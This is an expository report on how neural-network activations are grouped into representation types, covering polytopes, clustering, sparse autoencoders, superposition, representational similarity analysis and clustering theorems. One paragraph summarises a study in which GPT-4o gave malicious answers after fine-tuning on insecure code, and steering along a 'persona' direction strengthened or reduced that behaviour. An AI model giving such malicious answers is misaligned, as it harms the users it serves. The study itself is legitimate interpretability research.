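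Most inputs have many more dimensions than two, and then the result offers little relief. A small picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, and 1,000⁷⁸⁴ is 10²³⁵², vastly more than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) patterns that 1,000 units could form at all. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, gives a sharper version of the bound. For N units and d input dimensions, the expected number of regions is at most of the order of

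(TN)ᵈ / d!

when N is larger than d, where T depends on the network's parameters, and of the order of 2ᴺ otherwise. Even if the pictures varied along only 20 dimensions, the formula would give about 4 × 10⁴¹ for 1,000 units with T set to 1. No dataset has that many inputs.

These counts do not prove that every input has its own pattern, because regions differ in size and the data might fall in a few large ones. But in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance from an input to the nearest border, again with random starting weights, shrinks in proportion to the number of units. Doubling the units roughly halves how far an input can move before its pattern changes. If each pattern were a representation type, wider networks would tend to have narrower types, and two networks of different widths could hardly share any.

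Some borders also make no difference to the network's behavior. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero still switches on and off, so it splits a region into parts that the rest of the network treats identically. The essay *On polytopes* goes further and calls the shapes of individual regions mostly noise. It compares a ReLU network to a sine curve drawn by joining randomly chosen points on the curve with straight lines. The length of each line reveals almost nothing about the curve, although averages over many lines would reveal something about its slope.

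### Grouping the regions

Because single regions are too fine, Black and colleagues grouped them by clustering activations with HDBSCAN in two networks, the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small. In InceptionV1 they clustered activation vectors from one position in each image, and in GPT-2 they clustered one vector per token from a random sample of text. They judged that most of the clusters were each about one thing. A middle layer of InceptionV1 had clusters for particular kinds of animal, and later layers of GPT-2 had clusters for DNA strings and for specific emotional states.

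This experiment supports Shea's view as much as theirs, because it grouped activation vectors by nearness without using polytopes. In GPT-2 they also clustered the spline codes, measuring the distance between two codes by the number of units in different states (the Hamming distance). This measure has the advantage of staying the same when a unit's activations are rescaled. In an early layer, "http" clustered with "https", and in a later one, different terms for the patients in medical trials clustered together. The team found this mildly surprising, since a code omits how strongly each unit is active. Their explanation is that a code still confines the vector to a small region. But vectors with similar codes therefore tend to be near one another, so the clusters could be due to either the borders or nearness alone.

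A more direct test of the borders compared pairs of images in InceptionV1. For each pair, the team divided the Hamming distance between the images' codes by the Euclidean distance between their activation vectors, which gives the density of borders between them. Borders were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew in layers closer to the output, and did not appear in an untrained network. Training therefore tends to place borders where the class changes, but the tendency is far too weak for a border to mark the edge of a type.

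When the team multiplied an activation vector by larger and larger factors, the classifier eventually changed its answer. They expected this to happen where borders were dense, but this prediction did less well than the earlier ones. The densest borders lay between the vector and the origin, and many changes of answer occurred further out, where borders were sparse, so an answer can change without a dense band of borders. The team suggest that this happens because a small change in the linear function can move a large vector a long way.

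They also compared clusters of codes in GPT-2 with directions they had extracted from the activations using non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method. Most of these directions had a single meaning too, and kept it across many regions. On a strong version of the polytope view, a direction's meaning should change from region to region.

Black and colleagues acknowledge that clustering gives each vector exactly one label, as if the network could represent only one thing at a time. A photograph of a dog on a beach then needs a cluster for dogs on beaches, and nothing in the description connects that cluster to other dogs or other beaches. Sharkey later said that they chose clustering mainly to capture the single meaning of small regions, and that it was never a way to break representations into parts. In the paper, they defend the method by arguing that the nonlinearities may treat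 every combination of features differently, in which case each combination behaves like a separate feature. As a next step, they propose looking for several components in each spline code at once.

The researcher still has to decide which regions belong together. The paper treats the choice of algorithm as unimportant, on the grounds that any method that groups sufficiently nearby activations or codes should produce clusters that each have a single meaning. But the thresholds do not determine how near is sufficient. The researcher must also choose which layers the code covers, how to measure distance between codes and how small a group may be. These are much the same decisions that Shea's modeller faces.

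### Smooth activation functions and language models

The borders between polytopes are exact in ReLU networks, but not in the many language models whose units use smooth functions instead. GPT-2, for instance, uses GELU, which multiplies a unit's total z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU is close to ReLU far from zero but has no corner at zero. Between z = −0.1 and z = 0.1, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of GELU rises gradually from 0.42 to 0.58.

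A unit of this kind is never simply on or off. Sharkey explains that its state has to be described by a probabilistic code, and that the network's function at a given input becomes a blend of all the regions' linear functions, weighted by how much the input belongs to each region. The experiments on GPT-2's codes still recorded whether each total was above or below zero, but the resulting borders no longer separate two different linear functions. Attention is a further complication because it multiplies activations from different tokens together, and Black and colleagues leave open how to define polytopes in that case. Azhar's version handles smoothness better, because a threshold on the output is sharp even when the output changes gradually.

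*On polytopes* suggests dropping individual regions and keeping only statistics about them. A ReLU network's function bends sharply where the borders between regions are dense, so border density is a rough measure of curvature, which smooth networks also have. The essay cites an experiment in which the borders were densest around the training examples early in training and later moved to the boundaries between classes. This approach resembles Shea's processing topography analysis, which is also used to find places where a small movement has a large effect.

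The essay also discusses *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Solves Toxicity Detection and Generation*, a study of the language model Llama. As the essay's author tentatively reads it, the researchers computed summary statistics about the signs of units in a layer and trained a separate small model on them to tell toxic text from harmless text. The statistics evidently contain information about toxicity. But they describe how the network's function behaves around an input, much as temperature describes a gas, and many unrelated inputs could share the same values. They do not identify a region of activation space that Llama itself uses to represent toxicity.

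## The views that directions or distances carry content

Clusters and polytopes both divide activation space into regions, and each activation vector gets the label of the region it falls in. Two other views don't use regions. The directions view treats a vector as a sum of several directions, each standing for one property, so one vector can carry several contents. The distance view places content in the whole pattern of distances among a layer's vectors. Neither view requires gaps between groups of vectors, whereas Shea's radical version does.

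### Vectors as sums of directions

On the directions view, an activation vector h has the form

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction of length 1 that stands for a property, such as being a dog or being on a beach. Each f is zero or positive and gives the strength of that property in the input. Nearly all the strengths are zero for a typical input, because a photograph shows only a few of the things a network can recognise.

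The main reason to take such sums seriously is how the next layer reads them. A unit with weights w receives the total

w · h = f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + fₘ(w · dₘ)

so each property adds an amount that does not depend on which other properties are present. A unit can respond to dogs and ignore beaches if its weights have a large product with the dog direction and a product of zero with the beach direction. This independence ends at the activation function, which acts on the total. Black and colleagues relied on this point when they defended clustering.

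Suppose that a layer has two units, that the dog direction is (1, 0) and that the beach direction is (0, 1). Pictures with neither property, with only a dog, with only a beach and with both then lie at the four corners of a square. For k = 2, k-means has two equally good solutions, both with J = 1. One separates pictures with dogs from the rest, and the other separates pictures with beaches from the rest, so either grouping loses one of the properties. For k = 4, J falls to zero and every corner has its own cluster, but the cluster for dogs on beaches is as far from the cluster for dogs elsewhere as from the cluster for beaches without dogs. Twenty independent properties would need 2²⁰ (about a million) clusters but only twenty directions.

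A defender of clusters could recover both properties by grouping the vectors once along each axis, but would have to know the directions beforehand. Shea's modest version, in which vectors are combinations of cluster centres, comes closer to the directions view. But in this example dogs on beaches have a centre of their own, so one cannot tell from the centres alone that the vector combines a dog with a beach.

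The directions view also changes what a representation type is. The type for dogs contains every vector with a large enough dog component, and the type for beaches contains every vector with a large enough beach component. Types therefore overlap, since the vector for a picture of a dog on a beach belongs to both. Researchers also have to decide how large a component must be for a vector to belong to a type.

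### More properties than units

A layer of n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. When properties are represented along such directions, a change in one leaves the readings of the others unchanged. But there may be far more properties worth representing than units. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, describe the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks represent more properties than they have units by using directions that are not at right angles.

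Two units can represent three properties, A, B and C, if the properties' directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). This requires a layer whose values can be negative. The dot product of the activation vector and a property's direction gives a reading for that property.

| Properties present | Activation vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
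| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, a ReLU in the next layer removes the two negative readings, and the result is correct. When A and B occur together, each appears at half its strength. When all three occur together, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if the properties rarely occur together.

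*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found this pattern in very small networks trained to compress lists of made-up properties into a few units and then reconstruct them. When each property was rare, the networks stored more properties than they had units. For example, they stored five properties in two units by using directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon. Larger layers have room for many more properties, because the number of directions nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of units.

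Superposition would also explain why single units respond to so many unrelated inputs, which was one of Shea's objections to treating units as vehicles. If there are more directions than units, most directions can't align with a single unit's axis, so each unit responds a little to many properties.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from a large collection of activation vectors. It is itself a small network with two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of strengths, and the decoder adds up the directions in those proportions:

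f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Here ĥ is the rebuilt vector, W is a table of weights, and b and c hold constants. The number of directions, m, is usually much larger than the number of units in the layer. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to lower the average of this loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty on the strengths, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

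The penalty matters because many sums can give the same vector. In the example with three properties, the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both rebuild the vector (1, 0) with zero error, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second. Using the penalty therefore assumes that the description with the lowest total strength is the right one. This is plausible if few properties are present in each input, but the loss function cannot test it.

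K-means is what remains when each vector must be rebuilt from a single learned vector at a fixed strength. To see this, replace the penalty with a rule that exactly one strength equals 1 and all the others equal 0, drop the constant c, and let the learned vectors have any length. The rebuilt vector is then one of the learned vectors, dⱼ, and the loss is

‖h − dⱼ‖²

The best choice for h is the nearest learned vector. Added up over the whole dataset, the loss is J, the quantity that k-means tries to make small, and the best learned vectors are the means of their groups. The encoder needs only a small change too. Since

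‖h − dⱼ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2(h · dⱼ − ½‖dⱼ‖²)

the nearest mean is the one with the highest score h · dⱼ − ½‖dⱼ‖², which a unit with weights dⱼ and constant −½‖dⱼ‖² can compute. In the earlier example with six points, the final means were (2, 2) and (8, 7). The point C at (3, 4) scores 10 for the first mean and −4.5 for the second, so it joins the first group, as before. (Increasing λ in the original loss does not lead to k-means, because a large penalty pushes every strength to zero.)

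Clustering and direction-based methods differ partly in how many learned vectors they may combine to describe one activation vector. If each input had a single property at a fixed strength, the two methods could give the same answer.

Researchers can also use k-means to find directions. Klindt and colleagues ran it on activation vectors from an early layer of a ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier, trained on small pictures from ten categories. They treated each cluster mean as a direction, so that a picture could score highly on several at once. For each direction, they took the five pictures with the highest scores and used a second image network to measure how alike they looked. The k-means directions gave more uniform sets of pictures than single units did, and slightly more uniform sets than an early type of sparse autoencoder, with an average of −0.0159 against −0.0188 on an arbitrary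 scale. Using 128, 256 or 512 means made no difference.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge agreed only moderately with people's choices in an earlier experiment (0.71 at best, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the five top pictures show little about what a direction does at lower strengths. A direction whose top pictures look alike to people may also have no effect on the network's answers.

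Changing a direction's strength and watching the output is a better test of whether it carries content. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports such a test. Earlier work had found that GPT-4o, a language model, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions after further training on deliberately insecure code. The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after such training. One direction that had become stronger was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained model's activations reduced such answers.

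This resembles the test Shea proposed for clusters. It shows that the direction affects what the model does, but not that the model's activations divide into directions in only one way. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds or sizes find partly different directions, and some properties, such as the days of the week, seem to lie on circles instead of lines.

### Churchland, Fodor and Lepore

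The distance view comes from a philosophical theory of meaning known as state-space semantics. In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a network's concepts are positions in its activation space and that similar concepts have nearby positions. In his early examples, which Townsend describes, each axis stood for a property. A colour, for instance, was a point in a space with three axes, each measuring light in one range of wavelengths.

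Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that this view leaves sameness of meaning unexplained. We can say that two people have similar concepts only if we know that their concepts lie in the same space, which requires the axes to stand for the same properties. But whether two axes stand for the same property is itself a question about sameness of meaning. Fodor and Lepore therefore claimed that hidden layers of different sizes cannot share contents, because they have different numbers of axes.

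Fodor and Lepore also objected that the theory was holistic, meaning that it made the content of each thought depend on the content of every other. Two people who differed in any belief would then share no concepts, which Fodor and Lepore thought would make communication and language learning impossible.

In Churchland's revised account of 1998, the content of a point depends on where it lies relative to other points, especially the prototypes (the average point of each category), rather than on the axes. He had illustrated the idea with a network that recognised faces. Its hidden layer separated faces from other pictures and male faces from female ones, and a point halfway between the male and female prototypes stood for a face of ambiguous gender. But Townsend points out that this network had output units for gender, so its training required it to separate male faces from female ones.

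If one joins the prototypes by straight lines, they form a solid shape, and two networks represent a domain alike if their shapes match. Churchland suggested comparing each line AB in one network with the matching line A′B′ in the other:

similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

Two identical shapes score 1 if they are the same size, but 0.67 if one is twice the size of the other. This is a flaw if only relative distances matter.

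### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a measure for the distance view that does not have this flaw. They accept that contents depend on relations to other contents, but argue that it is possible to tell whether two networks have similar relations. Their method presents the same inputs to both networks, computes the Euclidean distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network, and correlates the two lists of distances. A correlation of 1 means that the distances rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

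For example, suppose that three inputs produce the activations 0, 1 and 4 in a layer with one unit, and (0, 0), (1.2, 1.6) and (4.8, 6.4) in a layer with two. The distances are 1, 4 and 3 in the first network and 2, 8 and 6 in the second, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. The method doesn't require matching the networks' axes, and shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging either set of points doesn't change the result.

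Laakso and Cottrell applied it to the colour-sorting networks that Shea cites, whose five categories were red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In the first experiment, all the networks had three hidden units but received the samples in one of four encodings, which the researchers compared to the sensory systems of different species:

- The "real" encoding used 12 light readings between 0 and 1.
- The binary encoding wrote the same readings as 96 binary digits.
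- The Gaussian encoding spread each reading over five units.
- The sequential encoding gave only the sample's number in the list, so that sample 345 became (0.3, 0.4, 0.5). It carried some information about colour because the list was in colour order.

They trained five networks on each encoding. Networks with the same encoding had hidden-layer correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with real, binary and Gaussian encodings were above 0.8, but the inputs themselves were already correlated, at about 0.6 to nearly 1. The sequential inputs were almost unrelated to the others, so they provided a harder test. The hidden layers of networks trained on them were still correlated with those of the other networks, though somewhat less.

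The second experiment, on networks with 1 to 10 hidden units, used only the sequential encoding and a version of the real encoding with 61 readings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.93 for each encoding. The correlation between hidden layers and inputs was only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the hidden layers were not simply copies of the inputs.

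This answers the objection about axes well, because networks with three and ten hidden units arranged the samples in nearly the same way. The evidence about different "species" is much weaker, because the correlation between networks with real and sequential inputs in the second experiment was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training is the most likely reason, but they did not test this. If they are right, two networks can learn the same task and still arrange its samples quite differently until they have trained longer.

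### Clusters or structure

The distances in two networks can also correlate highly because the networks form the same clusters. If both networks place the reds close together and far from everything else, and do the same for the other colours, then the same pairs will have small distances in both. The correlation will be positive even if the networks arrange the five groups differently. Such a correlation therefore cannot distinguish the distance view from Shea's, on which the networks share clusters and the arrangement of the clusters does not affect their content.

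Townsend made the comparison more precise by calculating three correlations for each pair of networks. The first used the distances between all points, as before. The second used only the distances between category prototypes, which show how the categories are arranged, and the third used distances between members of the same category. He trained some networks to recognise people from two sets of photographs, CAFE (10 people) and Yale (15 people), and others to judge the hue, lightness or saturation of colour samples. The table gives the average correlations between hidden layers; the colour rows are for the samples that Laakso and Cottrell used.

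| Task and hidden units | All points | Prototypes | Within categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFE faces, 80 units | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Yale faces, 80 units | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| CAFE faces, 5 to 25 units | 0.83 | 0.07 | below 0.1 |
| Yale faces, 5 to 25 units | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Hue, 2 to 25 units | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Lightness, 2 to 25 units | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Saturation, 5 to 25 units | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

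The small face networks recognised at least 91% of new photographs and had high overall correlations, but they had almost nothing in common in how they arranged the people. Shea's account allows networks to share the groups and little else, as these did. The larger face networks and the colour networks shared an arrangement as well as the groups.

For the colour networks, Townsend then asked whether this arrangement matched the colours themselves. He followed Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, who hold that a network represents a domain when relations among its activation vectors mirror relations in that domain. He placed the hues at equal distances around a circle, and the levels of lightness and saturation along lines, following a standard system for describing how people judge colours. Correlations between this layout and the networks' prototypes ranged from 0.89 to 0.97, although the training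 targets did not specify that yellow is more like green than like blue. Networks trained on different tasks with the same samples had much lower correlations with each other, from 0.07 to 0.57, so the arrangement depends on the task as well as the inputs.

He concludes that structural accounts explain these networks better than accounts based on clusters or polytopes, which give the arrangement no role in fixing content. His plots of hidden layers also count against a simple picture of clusters, because the points concentrate towards the corners and edges of activation space and some neighbouring groups have no substantial gap between them.

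However, part of the arrangement may come from the inputs. The distances between the average inputs for each category already correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with the distances between hidden-layer prototypes. It is also unclear whether the networks use the arrangement, since they only had to name the category. Townsend describes the further structure as "unexploited" content. Shea could accept every correlation in the table and reply that relations that don't affect the network's answers are not part of what it represents. The results favour structure over clusters as a description of the colour networks, but they leave open whether the structure carries content.

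The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón objected that Laakso and Cottrell's method requires both networks to receive identical inputs, whereas people learn the same concepts from different examples. Comparing prototypes solves this problem, because the networks don't need shared examples as long as their categories match. In a related test, Townsend compared networks trained on five hues with networks trained on ten hues and a larger set of samples. The prototypes for the five shared hues had a correlation of 0.90.

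### Similar distances from different features

A pattern of distances does not include labels. Five hues equally spaced around a circle form a regular pentagon, which matches itself in ten different ways, so the distances alone do not determine which corner is red. Churchland expected that real shapes would usually match in only one way, and brain research offers some support for this. Townsend cites work by Rajeev Raizada and Andrew Connolly, who analysed brain scans of six people for eight categories of stimulus. They tried every possible labelling of one person's activity patterns and chose the one whose distances best fitted the other people's. Across all six people, this method labelled 44 of the 48 patterns correctly.

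Neuroscientists now widely use Laakso and Cottrell's approach, which they call representational similarity analysis. They measure the distance between the responses to each pair of stimuli, record these distances in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix, and correlate the tables of two brains, or of a brain and a network. High correlations have led some researchers to conclude that image classifiers and the visual cortex represent objects in similar ways.

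Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, show that similar distances between activations don't guarantee that two systems detect the same properties. Suppose one system responds only to shininess and another only to shape. If the shiny objects in the test set also have similar shapes, as balloons and light bulbs do, the two systems will have similar distances.

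They first demonstrated the problem with two simple systems, one sensitive to the Euclidean distance between inputs and the other to the angle between them. When the inputs formed two groups around (1, 8) and (8, 1), both systems separated the groups, and the distances in one system were highly correlated with those in the other. When the groups were around (1, 1) and (8, 8), they were just as far apart but lay in the same direction from the origin, and the correlation was low. The score thus depended on the choice of inputs, although neither system had changed.

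A second study trained one image classifier on ordinary pictures from ten categories and another on the same pictures with a single added pixel, whose position gave away the category. The team chose the positions so that the distances between pixels followed the distances between categories in the ordinary network. The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying pictures almost perfectly with it and close to chance without it. Yet when the test pictures contained the pixel, the two networks were about as similar as two ordinary networks are to each other. The similarity was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the distances between categories.

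With the same method, networks that relied on a small patch in the picture matched recorded activity in the monkey visual cortex as well as networks trained on ordinary pictures did. In the last study, the researchers put the pixels for related categories, such as human and animal faces, near each other, without fitting the positions to any recorded distances. This was enough to match activity in the human visual cortex as well as an ordinary network did. Many properties of real pictures, such as colour and texture, follow the same hierarchy, so Dujmović and colleagues consider misleading scores likely in practice. They acknowledge that they have not shown that any published result is due to such a property.

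A holist could reply that the pattern of distances is the representation, so the two networks represent the pictures alike. But the distances match only when the pixel is present, so the holist would have to say which set of inputs fixes the content. The holist also could no longer distinguish representing a dog from representing the position of a pixel, or explain why the pixel network fails on ordinary photographs. To keep that distinction, the holist would have to link the points to the world, as the older theories of content require.

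Clusters and directions can mislead in the same way. As long as the dog pictures contained the pixel, the pixel network would also have a cluster for them and a direction along which the highest-scoring pictures all showed dogs. In either case, the researcher has to vary the inputs to find out what the network detects.

### The layer and the metric

Both views describe one layer at a time, but neither gives a way to choose the layer. This hardly matters for the networks studied by Laakso and Cottrell and by Townsend, which had a single hidden layer, but deep networks have many. Dujmović and colleagues compared networks at the last convolutional layer. Klindt and colleagues chose an early layer because their similarity measure agreed best with people's judgements there, but that result concerns the measure and doesn't show where the network represents anything.

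The distance view also needs a metric. Dujmović and colleagues cite a comparison of several metrics on brain recordings in which the best metric varied between studies. A more serious problem arises in networks with ReLU units, where multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the distances between activation vectors but not the network's outputs. For example, if three inputs produce the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is closer to the first than the third is. Scaling up the first unit in this way changes the second vector to (10, 0), which is farther from the first than the third is. A theory that places content in Euclidean distances would imply that the contents have changed, even though the network's outputs are the same.

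This problem affects the directions view less, because the smaller outgoing weights cancel the change and each property still contributes the same amount to the next layer. But a sparse autoencoder's loss function measures error by squared Euclidean distance, so errors on the enlarged unit now count a hundred times as much. An autoencoder trained on the rescaled vectors may therefore learn different directions, even though the network still does the same thing.

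## The view that any grouping is the analyst's choice

Every view so far leaves decisions to the researcher, such as the metric, the number of groups, the layers that a code covers or the size of a penalty. A sceptic concludes that groups of activation vectors reflect these decisions, and that the network contains no representation types to find. Pluralists take the more moderate view that one network can have several legitimate groupings, each suited to a different purpose. The best-known support for the sceptic is a theorem about clustering.

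### Kleinberg's theorem

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, treats a clustering method as a function f. It takes the distances d between the points of a finite set and returns a partition of those points into groups. He asks for three properties:

- **Scale invariance.** For every d and every positive number λ, f(λd) = f(d). Changing the unit of measurement does not change the groups.
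- **Richness.** For every partition of the points, there are some distances for which f returns it.
- **Consistency.** Suppose that f returns the partition C for d. If new distances d′ are no larger than d within the groups of C and no smaller than d between them, f returns C for d′ too.

No function has all three properties if there are at least two points. If a function f had all three, then by richness some distances d₁ would make f put every point in its own group, and other distances d₂ would make it put all the points in one group. We can multiply d₂ by a number λ large enough that every distance in λd₂ is at least as large as in d₁. Every pair of points is in different groups under d₁, so moving from d₁ to λd₂ can only increase the distances between groups. Consistency then requires f(λd₂) to keep every point separate, but scale invariance requires it to equal f(d₂), which puts all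 the points in one group.

Excluding these two extreme partitions would not help much. Kleinberg proved that a clustering function with scale invariance and consistency can never return a partition for some distances and a subdivision of it for other distances between the same points. If the function separates dogs from cats for some distances, it cannot merge them into a group of mammals for others and leave the remaining groups unchanged.

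Kleinberg showed that any two of the properties are compatible, using single-linkage clustering with three different rules for when to stop merging. Each rule violates a different property and satisfies the other two. The table applies the three rules to the six points from the start of this report.

| Stop merging when | Groups | Property given up |
|---|---|---|
| k groups remain (k = 2) | {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} | Richness: no distances produce three groups |
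| the next merge is longer than r (r = 4) | {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} | Scale invariance: if all distances are ten times larger, every point is alone |
| the next merge is longer than a fraction α of the largest distance (α = 0.3) | {A, B}, {C}, {D, E, F} | Consistency: moving D, E and F away changes the other groups |

In the last row, the largest distance is 10, so the limit is 3. C stays alone because its nearest neighbour, B, is 3.16 away. Moving D, E and F three units to the right raises the largest distance to 12.53 and the limit to 3.76. C now joins A and B, although the distances among those three points have not changed.

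K-means does not satisfy richness because the user picks k. Kleinberg proved that it also violates consistency when there are enough points relative to k. For activation vectors, scale invariance is the hardest property to give up, because rescaling a ReLU layer can leave the network's outputs unchanged.

### Scoring groupings instead

Ackerman and Ben-David argued in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) that the contradiction comes from how Kleinberg framed the problem. Tightening the groups and widening the gaps should not make a grouping worse, but Kleinberg's condition also requires that grouping to remain the best one. In their example, six good groups change in the permitted way and end up as three tight pairs of groups. Grouping into three is now better than grouping into six, even though the grouping into six is no worse than before.

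Ackerman and Ben-David therefore restate the conditions for a quality measure, which scores each grouping. Rescaling the distances must leave the score unchanged, and tightening groups or widening the gaps between them must not make it worse. Every partition must score best for some set of distances, except the partition that puts all points in one group and the one that puts each point in its own. They prove that these conditions are compatible by giving measures that meet all of them, along with a fourth condition that the score must not depend on how the points are labelled.

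One of their measures, Relative Margin, picks a representative from each group. For every other point, it divides the distance to the nearest representative by the distance to the second nearest, then averages these ratios. The score is the lowest average that any choice of representatives gives. Another measure, Weakest Link, finds the largest step needed to move between any two points of the same group by way of other members, and divides it by the shortest distance between groups. Lower scores are better on both measures.

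| Grouping | Relative Margin | Weakest Link |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| {A, B}, {C}, {D}, {E, F} | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Relative Margin favours the two groups and Weakest Link favours the four. The restated conditions remove the contradiction, but the researcher still has to choose a measure, and more data would not settle the choice. *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering* points out that even someone who knew exactly how the data were generated would need a quality measure, and that the literature contains an overwhelming number of them.

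The theorem also has little bearing on any particular network. Richness and consistency concern how a clustering function behaves across different sets of distances, but a trained network, a collection of inputs and a metric supply only one set. For that set, the three conditions do not rule out any partition. The network may still have groups that are easy to find. For instance, if every distance within a group is smaller than every distance between groups, single and complete linkage both find those groups at some height of the tree.

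Both groupings in the table pass this test, and so does {A, B}, {C}, {D, E, F}. The three groupings do not conflict, because the smaller groups lie inside the larger ones, as Shea's clusters for dogs and cats might lie inside a cluster for mammals. But the distances alone do not determine which level to use.

### True clusters for a purpose

Christian Hennig argues in *What are the true clusters?* (2015) that no general definition of a true cluster exists because people cluster data for different reasons. One researcher may want to compress data, which requires each group's centre to represent its members well, while another may be looking for meaningful patterns (Hennig, 2017). The 2015 paper lists 13 properties that a researcher may want, including small distances within groups, large gaps between them, high density, stability and few groups. Some of these properties conflict. For example,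 a dense, connected region can be so long that points at its two ends are far apart.

Hennig illustrates this with a single two-dimensional probability distribution with five Gaussian components. Two components share a centre, so the distribution has only four peaks. Two of the peaks have no deep valley between them, so at a suitable density threshold there are only three dense regions. The best k-means partition with k = 5 differs from all of these groupings. It looks odd, but it is right for someone who wants five centres that represent the points as well as possible. The distribution is fully known, so none of this disagreement comes from noise or a small sample.

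He also questions examples in which the right answer seems obvious. Textbooks often show a ball of points with a ring around it and say that k-means fails because it does not separate the two. But the largest distances in the data are between points on opposite sides of the ring, so the ring is a poor group for anyone who wants the members of a group to be close together.

Hennig holds that some groupings are better than others. He distinguishes constructive aims, such as dividing customers into convenient market segments, from realist aims, such as finding biological species. A researcher with a realist aim must explain how the real divisions would show up in the data, and must be willing to change the method if the results do not fit. Hennig recommends confirming such results on new data. He also warns that real categories need not form clusters. For example, men and women may give much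 the same answers to an attitude survey.

Shea's aim is realist in this sense, because he wants groups that explain how a network gets its answers right. That aim favours some of Hennig's properties over others. If a later layer responds in the same way to every point in a long, thin region of activation space, a method that splits the region to keep distances within each group short is a bad choice for this purpose.

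### Different metrics, different vehicles

A similar argument in the philosophy of neuroscience concerns the choice of distance metric. Researchers who compare brains with networks often use correlation distance, which subtracts each vector's mean from its entries and then compares the directions of the results. Adding the same number to every entry of a vector therefore doesn't change its correlation distance from other vectors. For example, (1, 2, 3) is closer to (5, 6, 7) than to (1, 3, 2) by correlation distance (0 versus 0.5), but farther from it by Euclidean distance (6.93 versus 1.41).

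Suppose that a vehicle is a group of similar activity patterns that later stages use to tell one kind of object from another. The overall strength of the response is then part of the vehicle under Euclidean distance but not under correlation distance. The two metrics therefore amount to different hypotheses about the mechanism, and researchers seldom test which one fits the task, although the choice can affect their conclusions. In 2014, Ramírez and colleagues recorded responses to faces at five angles in a face-sensitive region of the human brain. With correlation distance, the data favoured the hypothesis that each neuron prefers a single view over the hypothesis that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, but with Euclidean distance they fitted both.

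The grouping also depends on which measurements the analyst includes. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, discusses brain scans from a visual area in which responses to faces and bodies formed distinct groups. The groups became less distinct as the researchers included more of the small blocks of tissue that a scanner records, and with 10,000 blocks the distinction almost disappeared. There were good theoretical reasons to believe in the distinction and to treat the less responsive blocks as noise, but selecting data this way can also bias results towards a favoured hypothesis.

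Kieval nevertheless rejects the sceptical conclusion. On his view, scientists' interests determine which patterns they study, but a pattern must support predictions that are better than chance and survive small changes in the underlying state. He compares this with describing a computer chess game by the positions of the pieces instead of the pixels on the screen. The description leaves out much, but the person using it does not invent the positions.

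In an artificial network, the weights are available, so researchers can check some of the assumptions behind a metric. If a unit's incoming weights add up to zero, as with the weights (2, −2), adding a constant to every activation leaves its total unchanged. For that unit, a metric that counts the constant includes a difference that the unit ignores. GPT-2 goes further. Before each attention step and each ReLU-like layer, it subtracts the mean from an activation vector and divides by the standard deviation. Two vectors with a correlation distance of 0 are then effectively the same input to that step. (GPT-2 also carries the original vector forward, so its length can still matter later.)

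### Content as a gloss

The arguments so far concern how to group activation vectors. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Frances Egan holds that representational vehicles, the internal states that carry content, are real, but that their content depends partly on the interests of whoever is explaining the system. Her "theory proper" describes the mathematical function that a system computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and how internal states correlate with things in the environment. She thinks this is enough to explain why the system succeeds or fails. She treats the claim that a state represents an edge or a fly as a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory with the ability it explains.

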